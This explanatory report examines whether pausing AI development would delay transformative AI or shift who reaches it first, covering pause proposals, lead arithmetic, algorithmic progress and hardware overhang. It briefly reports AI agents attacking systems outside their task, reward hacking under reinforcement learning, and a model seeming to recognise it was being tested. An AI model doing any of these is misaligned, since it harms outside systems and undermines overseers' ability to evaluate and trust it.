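# Would a pause in AI development delay transformative AI, or only change who builds it first?

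## The question and the arithmetic of who arrives first

A pause in AI development is a deliberate stop to some or all of the work that makes the most capable AI models more capable. People who call for one usually want time for research on keeping AI systems under control, protection against theft, or law to catch up. Whether they would get that time also depends on what other developers do, because several companies in the United States and China are working towards the same capabilities. If the leading company stopped for a year, the capabilities it was about to reach might arrive a year later, or the second-place company might reach them on nearly the same date.

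### Transformative AI and its milestones

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, says that definitions of such an impact vary. With a definition this broad, the arrival of transformative AI is hard to date, just as nobody can name the month in which the industrial revolution arrived. Without a specific arrival date, it is hard to support a claim that a pause would delay AI by four months.

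The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2047 or 2116, depending on how it was defined. The project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also considered predicting its arrival from revenue. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually, a rate at which it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this method some weight, but they note that revenue trends change often and that nobody knows what level of revenue would count. They therefore forecast capabilities instead, starting from measurements of the length of software tasks an AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person.

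Three of the AI Futures Project's milestones recur in the debate about pauses. An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a plainer test, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system may still be poor at what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researchers in research taste, and makes all human AI researchers obsolete. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. TED-AI comes closest to transformative AI in the ordinary sense, though the group calls its translation from research skill to general skill very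 rough.

In November 2026, all of the group's forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 without a large deliberate slowdown, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. On either view, a delay of a few months would be a sizeable share of the time remaining.

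How much it matters who reaches SAR first depends on how fast AI improves afterward, and the AI Futures Project is much less sure about that. In some of its simulations, superintelligence follows SAR within months. In others, the acceleration fades until more computing power becomes available. A three-month lead could be decisive if progress is fast and make almost no difference if it is slow.

### Proposals since 2023

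In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months.

A letter of July 2026 came from inside the industry and asked for less. Its text is in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The 1,224 signers, all employees of companies that build the most capable models, requested that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem of the second-placed developer seen from inside. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter,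 and the number of signers later passed 1,300, by the count of Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. Two things had changed by the autumn of 2026. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

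The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic could commit on its own only to the evaluators. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, although the last of the international step's four levels is a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

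On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further on its own and delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if progress on safety fell short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, the Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA para reforçar segurança* (2026).

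In the same announcement, Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold and set a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is also moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*). Amodei proposed legislation for the whole industry, including a mandatory waiting period that would initially be 60 to 90 days, according to Exame.

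Nobody outside Anthropic can check the length of the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining starts. The post still argues that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had disclosed before the headlines that it was putting off a new base model for more than a month, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing.

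### What stops, and who stops

Anthropic's measures differ in what they stop, which matters more than how many weeks they last. A pause can stop a single training run, all capability research, growth in computing power, or public release.

Delaying one training run, as in Anthropic's delay to January, leaves the researchers and most of their computers free for other work. A pause on all capability research is much broader, because it also covers the small experiments and new methods that would benefit the next large run. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a narrower restriction on capability research, which continues but without the newest model's help. Alignment, security and safety work may use that model from the first day.

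Limits on computing power restrict either the supply of chips or the number a developer may use. Researchers can still find better methods with the chips they have. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* groups these limits with restrictions on using AI to automate AI research, since both take inputs away from the developer.

A pause on public release does not slow the developer's research. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches. The loss was commercial. A company can still use an unreleased model to write code and help train its successor, and the AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder and SAR milestones by what an AI can do inside the company that built it. A hold on release can therefore last for months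 without delaying either milestone. For the same reason, ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing.

A pause can apply to one company, as in November 2026, or to one country, as it would if the United States wrote waiting periods or limits on computing power into law. It can also apply to everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement of this last kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research. The agreement would include verification because the parties do not trust one another. Semafor's *View* describes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, as a temporary US–Chinese pause of frontier research.

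People who argue about "a pause" often have different combinations in mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason given is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Zvi reads that as an objection to a pause by Anthropic or by the United States while China carries on. It has no force against a pause that includes China, and Zvi complains that Amodei never says whether such a pause would be desirable. (Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and a belief that companies can build it safely, would apply to a pause by everyone too.)

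### The earliest date counts

The world reaches a milestone when the first developer reaches it. If developers 1 to *n* would arrive on dates $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, the world's arrival date is the smallest of these:

$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$$

Suppose there are two developers. The leader is due to reach some milestone, say SAR, in month 24, and the follower in month 30. The leader stops all work for a while, then resumes exactly where it left off, while the follower carries on as before.

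| Length of the leader's pause | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | World's arrival date | Net delay | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 24 | 0 | Leader |
| 3 months | Month 27 | Month 30 | Month 27 | 3 months | Leader |
| 6 months | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 30 | 6 months | Tie |
| 12 months | Month 36 | Month 30 | Month 30 | 6 months | Follower |
| 24 months | Month 48 | Month 30 | Month 30 | 6 months | Follower |

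A 3-month pause delays the milestone by the full 3 months, and the leader still arrives first, with half its original margin. A 12-month pause delays the milestone by only 6 months, because the leader's rival then arrives first. The net delay is the length of the pause or the gap between the two original arrival dates, whichever is smaller. Once the pause is longer than the gap, each further month puts the former leader another month behind without delaying the milestone any further.

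With more developers, the delay depends on the gap between the leader and the next developer that does not pause. Suppose the follower due in month 30 is Chinese, and a second American company is due in month 26. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the milestone is delayed by 2 months and the second American company reaches it first. If both American companies pause for 12 months, the delay is 6 months and the Chinese developer is first. If all three pause, the delay is the full 12 months and the order stays the same. Getting more developers to pause raises the maximum delay, and a longer pause adds delay only up to that maximum.

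In his November essay, as reported by WPXI, Amodei wrote that each leading American company is seldom more than a few months ahead of the next, and that their lead over Chinese developers is seldom more than six months to a year. He used these figures to argue that six weeks is a substantial concession. They also imply that a company pausing alone could rarely delay a milestone by more than a few months, however long it stopped, and that it could lose first place by pausing for even six weeks if its nearest rival were close.

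A six-month lead usually means that the follower's models are now where the leader's were six months ago. The arithmetic depends instead on the gap between the future dates on which leader and follower will arrive. These gaps are equal only if the follower covers the same ground as fast as the leader did, and with AI accelerating AI research, that is far from certain.

### Two corrections

The table is based on two assumptions that are both probably wrong: that the leader resumes exactly where it stopped, and that the follower ignores the pause.

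A leader that pauses one training run usually recovers some of the lost time. Its researchers keep testing methods at a smaller scale, and new chips may arrive, so the run starts later but from a better position. If the leader pauses for 3 months and recovers 1, it arrives in month 26, a net delay of 2 months. But a company that moves its senior pretraining staff to security work might lose more time than the pause itself lasted.

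The follower may also slow down when the leader pauses, because it has less to copy. Followers can train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), adopt methods the leader has already shown to work, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6–7 months behind the United States with such help and would be 13–14 months behind without it. The follower need not slow down immediately, since it can still use everything already public. But as it catches up, it has less left to copy and must make further advances on its own.

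This changes the comparison between kinds of pause. ChinaTalk gives the example of a hold on releases. If copying saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold back each model for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research, by contrast, slow the leader itself. Under those limits, ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a substantial part of its lead, but probably not all of it. The size of this effect depends on how much followers gain from copying. If American companies block distillation by other means, their followers will already have slowed down, and a pause will slow them less.

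Both corrections help the leader stay in front, but the leader's catch-up can make the milestone arrive earlier, and the follower's slowdown can make it arrive later. In the 12-month pause example, with invented but plausible numbers, a leader that wins back 4 of the 12 months arrives in month 32 instead of 36. A follower that loses 3 months because it has nothing to copy arrives in month 33 instead of 30. The leader is then first by a month, instead of 6 months behind as in the table, and the milestone is delayed by 8 months instead of 6. If the leader had won back 8 months, it would have arrived in month 28, well ahead of the follower, but the year's pause would have delayed the milestone by only 4 months.

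A pause can change when transformative AI arrives, who builds it first, or both. The size of each effect depends on quantities that had only assumed values in the example. The first is how much of the lost time a developer recovers through research it continues during the pause.

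## What research continues when large training runs stop

Amodei expects Anthropic's ongoing smaller-scale research to make up some, but by no means all, of the time lost to the delayed training run, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such research can make up more of that time if ideas and small experiments are enough to improve methods, because most progress then continues while the large run is delayed. If researchers need big experiments, a limit on computing power slows improvements in methods as well as the training of models.

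### How methods improve

A developer can make a model more capable by using more computing power to train it, or by getting more out of the same amount. The second is called algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better training data in it as well as better algorithms. Researchers usually express this progress as a multiplier, so methods that reach the old result with a third of the computing power are three times as efficient.

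Researchers usually test ideas on small models first. To test a new way to arrange the layers of a network, for example, a researcher trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares how well they predict text. If the change helps, the researcher tries it on larger models, and changes that still work go into the next big run. For the price of its largest run, a developer can afford a thousand trials at a thousandth of the size. But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux in the debate over whether better software alone could make AI improve explosively.

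Developers can also keep improving models they have already pretrained. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It has produced some of the largest recent gains. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a freshly pretrained model predicts text, so lower is better. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, compares the losses of several models with their scores on a capability scale that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost exactly the same loss, 0.904, and o3's was 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.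 Three Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. That 10.5-point gain is slightly larger than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in 2026.

So a pause on pretraining alone would leave a major source of progress in place. The pause might even strengthen that source, because Kaplan expects developers under a pretraining cap to turn to smaller models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, since a badly designed task can teach a model to maximize its score rather than do what was intended. The evidence so far is thin. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better, but the best-behaved model also seemed to recognize most often that it was being tested.

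### Ideas or experiments

People who think computing power is the main limit can cite MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, which traces many of the founding ideas of AI to the 1950s and 1960s, when nobody had the machines to carry them out. People who think labour is the main limit reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones, design them more carefully and learn more from small ones.

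Economists describe this disagreement using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, computing power and labour are substitutes, and many automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the computing power to run their experiments. At σ = 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

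*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies responded by shifting strongly towards computing power, then computing power and researchers are probably substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which means the two are highly substitutable.

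Whitfill and Wu then accounted for experiments growing along with the models they are meant to improve. Researchers may learn little about a model thousands of times larger than GPT-2 from a test that was informative about GPT-2. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research budget divided by the size of its largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, although each operation became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and experiments look like near-perfect complements.

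Neither result deserves much confidence. The sample has only 27 observations, and the companies do not publish what they spend on experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research as on training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. The companies have better data but guard them closely. METR, an independent testing organisation, saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

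The data also end before AI did much of the research. Automated researchers need chips to run, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the computing power for running models as a possible bottleneck, separate from the computing power for experiments and training. A limit on all of a developer's chips therefore reduces both its experiments and the work its automated researchers can do, while a delay to one training run does not.

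### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the view that progress is limited by experiments and forecast an AI's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that it completes half of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power that developers used for research and training also grew exponentially.

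Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ the computing power spent on training, $E$ the power spent on experiments, and $A$ the efficiency of current methods. Two equations link them:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

In the first equation, capability depends on effective training compute, which is computing power multiplied by how well the developer uses it. In the second, methods improve faster when researchers run more experiments, but each further improvement is harder to find, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. Neither equation includes researchers' labour.

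Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that methods grow at a percentage rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experiments grow steadily, this rate settles at the point where the rising difficulty exactly offsets the extra experiments. Writing $g$ for growth rates, that point is

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

The steady growth of both time horizons and computing power implies that $F$ is a power law, in which each 1% of extra effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage $\gamma$. If training and experiments both grow at rate $g$, then

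$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Everything multiplying $g$ is constant, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. A complete freeze would slow progress more, because researchers would face increasingly hard problems with a fixed number of experiments, and improvement in methods would slow towards zero.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same methods and differ mostly in size, so the law predicts a straight line when time horizon and training compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time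 horizon nearly three times as long, though the line flattens slightly at the top.

This test supports the link between training compute and capability. It cannot show that experiments lead to better methods, which matters most for a pause. The historical trends cannot show this either, because staff numbers were rising over the same years.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the line does flatten for large models, the delays are longer still, at seven years instead of two for week-long tasks.

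These delays depend on a model that omits labour and so excludes a software-only singularity, in which automated researchers improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human staff to the equation for methods. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, which barely changes the result. But they assume that labour grows as fast as OpenAI's payroll, about 1.6-fold a year, and automated researchers could multiply much faster. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only until a software-only singularity begins, if one does.

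### What past innovations needed

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked instead at how much computing power people had used to invent the methods in today's models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, both of which have detailed public documentation. For each innovation, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in the original paper's experiments and the capacity of the hardware used to run them.

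Many of the 36 innovations took little computation to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

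Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a cap on computing power. About half would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably do little to slow it in rival countries.

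However, the computing requirements for innovations are rising. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. If those rates continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need 10²⁴ operations and roughly 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level would block many innovations, although it would be only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

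Barnett's totals understate the compute a research programme uses, because published experiments leave out the failures and often the later work that confirms an idea on large models. But researchers short of chips would have used less compute, and some of the blocked innovations would have been found anyway. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, which is a more serious problem because losing half of them could mean losing a tenth of the progress or nearly all of it.

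### Gains that appear only at scale

A few innovations account for most of the measured gains. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that improvement came from. They removed modern components one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same result. Most components contributed less than a factor of two. Together they contributed less than tenfold, which was also less than the product of their separate effects.

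The researchers then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with scale. The advantage was about 8-fold at a low standard of performance, 29-fold at a higher one, and 352-fold when extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023. Developers gained another 3.7-fold by changing how they divide computing power between larger models and more data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the whole decade of progress may have brought only about a 20-fold improvement, less than hardware improved over the same period.

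The Transformer would have easily passed Barnett's test, since inventing it took few operations. But most of its benefit came later, as developers used it to train larger models. A strict cap on training in 2017 would have allowed the invention but prevented most of that benefit.

The change in how developers divide computing power between model size and training data shows a different problem. The earlier rule, published in 2020 by Kaplan, Amodei and others, came from experiments that were too small, and it led developers to train models on too little data. The old and new rules perform about equally well at modest sizes and diverge only in larger runs, so researchers under a tight cap on computing power might never have noticed the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits like that to make such improvements harder both to discover and to use.

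The study's experiments were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 2023 figures are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude. The study also covers only the period before reinforcement learning became important. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, but it finds no conclusive evidence.

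Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every 7 months when training budgets grow as they did historically, and about every 13 months when training is held at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed scale comes from the switch to the Transformer. Forethought's underlying totals are larger than those in the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, so the ratio between the two doubling times is more useful than either figure. It suggests that capping the size of training runs roughly halves the speed at which methods improve.

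The same evidence could support the opposite conclusion for a cap at today's level. Past progress at 10¹⁸ operations is a poor guide to what researchers might find with runs a hundred million times larger, which they have had much less time to study. Forethought accepts that accounting for scale dependence could raise as well as lower estimates of progress with fixed computing power.

### A tenfold cut

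A government that wanted to slow AI sharply could go beyond capping single runs and take away most of a developer's chips. In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, cutting a company's research compute to a tenth makes its progress about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and training. A company that would need a year to get from one level of capability to another with its inputs frozen would need about six years after the cut.

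It may seem odd that a tenfold cut does not produce a tenfold slowdown. At first it does. Let $X$ be effective training compute, $T$ the rate at which the company spends computing power on training, and $S$ the efficiency of its methods. Then

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = TS$$

and capability grows at the percentage rate $TS/X$. When $T$ falls to a tenth, so does this rate. But the company still has its best model, and its researchers go on improving $S$. Growth therefore picks up again until $X$ and $S$ are rising at the same speed. From then on, progress is as fast as the improvement of methods, which has slowed by less than ten times.

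The final slowdown, $N$, has two causes. The company does less research, because it can run fewer experiments, and this alone slows the improvement of methods by some factor $k$. It must also reach each level of capability with less hardware, so it needs better methods than it would otherwise have needed, and better methods are harder to find. At the same capability, its methods must be $10/N$ times as efficient. With $\beta$ again standing for how quickly ideas get harder to find,

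$$N = k\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \left(k \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If research slows fourfold and $\beta$ is 1 (both invented values), $N$ is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. $N$ is close to $k$ if ideas barely get harder to find, and approaches 10 if they get harder very quickly.

These simulations count both human and AI labour as research, but during the period of rapid progress they give almost all of the weight to experiments, based on a poll of AI researchers. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast methods are improving now. A cut two years before the Automated Coder milestone, while humans still do more of the work, slows progress by a factor of about 5 instead of 6. These slowdowns are relative to a company whose computing power has stopped growing, and would be larger relative to one that keeps buying chips.

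Barnett's conclusion that caps do little is compatible with this result because it concerns a different restriction. A company with a tenth of its chips could still run almost any single experiment on Barnett's list, but it could run only a tenth as many, and Barnett did not estimate how much that matters. People who believe good researchers can pick the right experiment in advance will expect the loss to be small. Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures Project expect it to be large. Their equations for how methods improve are nearly the same, and their numbers differ mainly because one models slower growth in computing power, which still leaves the company better equipped every year, and the other models an immediate tenfold cut.

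If labour proved a good substitute for experiments, both forecasts of a large slowdown would shrink, though not to zero, because large models still need large training runs and automated researchers still need chips. There is therefore more reason to expect a substantial slowdown when a restriction covers all research compute. For a delay like Anthropic's, which leaves the chips in place, none of these results predicts that methods would improve much more slowly. Moving staff to safety work may slow the company's progress more.

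### How long a fixed cap holds

A cap on the size of training runs weakens every year, because better methods allow more capability under the same limit. Estimates of the rate vary. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct about 2.1-fold a year for pretraining up to 2023, and Ho and colleagues estimated 2.8-fold in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues, who include improvements made after pretraining, get 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, estimates about sixfold.

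Anthropic's recent disclosures fit the higher figures better. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any one run. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use it. This is compatible with the view that experiments limit progress. The size of the largest run has become a poor guide to capability, but the total number of chips may matter as much as ever.

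To see what a sixfold rate implies, suppose that some dangerous capability would take 10²⁷ operations to reach with today's methods, and that every developer in the world must stay below 10²⁶. Methods have to become ten times as efficient before anyone can reach it. At a rate of $r$-fold a year, a gap of $G$ closes after

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

For a tenfold gap and a sixfold rate, that is 1.29 years, or 15.4 months. At threefold a year it would be 25 months.

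The cap's net delay is shorter, because the world would have needed some time to reach the capability even without a cap. Suppose the largest training runs would otherwise have kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. With methods also improving sixfold a year, effective training compute would have grown almost 25-fold a year.

| Extra effective compute needed | Months with no cap | Months with a cap, methods improving sixfold a year | Months with a cap, methods improving at half that pace |
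|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.6 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 100 times | 17.3 | 30.8 | 61.7 |
| 1,000 times | 25.9 | 46.3 | 92.5 |

If methods keep improving at full speed, the cap delays the tenfold level by about 7 months and the hundredfold level by about 14. The last column assumes, as Forethought suggests, that methods progress at roughly half the pace when training runs stop growing. Efficiency then doubles half as often, rising about 2.4-fold a year, and the delays become about 22 and 44 months, more than three times as long. Whether methods depend on scale therefore affects the result far more than whether the rate is sixfold or fivefold.

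Better methods would take longer to overcome a lower cap. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations, according to Forethought. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would come within that limit after 31 months if better methods cut the computation needed sixfold a year, or after 50 months if they cut it threefold. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into such methods, a restriction that Scher and colleagues themselves call controversial and normally a bad idea. Forethought argues that if most improvements depend on scale, the cap would last longer by itself and there would be less need to police research.

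A cap at 10²⁶ operations would barely constrain Anthropic, judging by the models it released in 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure to define frontier models, though neither law caps training. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. Even under a much lower limit on single runs, a developer could still run experiments in the rest of its data centres and on any new chips it bought while the limit was in force.

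## Computing power that accumulates during a pause

Suppose a government forbids training runs above a certain size for two years. Chipmakers keep producing chips and builders keep finishing data centres, because companies also need them to serve customers. When the ban ends, the largest run a developer can carry out is several times larger than when the ban began. The developer immediately trains a model at that scale, capability jumps, and the developer makes up much of the two-year delay. Computing power that builds up this way, unused for frontier development, is usually called a hardware overhang.

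A developer can use the chips to serve customers during the ban and move them to training afterwards. A company that pauses alone can also build up an overhang, since the chips it ordered earlier keep arriving.

Better methods and more money would add to the jump. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, points out that developers would get more from each chip after the pause, so investors would expect higher returns and pay for larger training runs. The post describes an incomplete "snap back", in which AI progresses faster than usual for a while but doesn't quite catch up to where it would have been without a pause.

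### When an overhang can form

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists the conditions that must hold for a limit on training compute to cause rapid progress later. The limit must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. Developers must also be able to catch up to where they would have been without the limit. For that, the supply of chips must have kept growing while it was in place, and a large jump in scale must work without the usual steps in between.

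The essay contrasts two simple models of catching up. In one, capability follows an underlying curve, and a developer returns to that curve as soon as the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a six-month pause delays progress by six months. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. The answer also determines whether a leader that pauses alone gives up its lead, because the overhang that worries people about a worldwide pause would also help a single company recover its position.

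**A sudden end.** Chips that pile up for years cause a jump only if someone lifts or evades the limit. A limit could end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it out of fear of a foreign rival's progress. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. A company's own pause usually ends suddenly, since training starts on a particular day, but a short pause creates little overhang. A developer whose computing power doubles every six months gains about 17% in six weeks.

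The supply of chips would probably keep growing during a short pause, because most of the new hardware would have been ordered before it began. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Building a data centre takes one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. A six-month pause would end before a change in orders much affected the number of working chips.

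A pause of several years could reduce the supply of computing power. According to Epoch AI, investors prefer to pay for one expansion and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. If developers may not train better models, investors get that evidence later, which delays the next round of building. felipecalerof adds that weaker demand would slow improvements in chips, because manufacturers learn by producing in volume. With research limits lasting five years, the overhang would therefore grow more slowly each year.

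This argument has no data behind it, and strong demand for existing models would weaken it. If customers want more AI than companies can supply, companies will keep buying chips even if training is paused. But those chips will be serving paying customers, and a developer that wants them for a very large training run will have to turn some of those customers away.

Lead times also limit how quickly developers can expand once a restriction ends. At first they can use only the data centres that already exist, and they cannot build ten times as many within weeks, however much they spend. xAI built its 100,000-chip Colossus cluster in 122 days, but Epoch AI treats that as exceptional. If a long pause had discouraged investment, the shortage of data centres would last for years after the pause ended, and the net delay could be longer than the pause itself.

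Developers usually increase the size of their training runs step by step and learn from each one. After a pause, they might skip steps. AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, but cannot say how much better. It asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same computing power in 2018 would have been, but nobody can run that experiment. The 2020 rule for dividing computing power between model size and data was mistaken because it extrapolated from small experiments to large models, which is some evidence that skipping steps leads to worse results.

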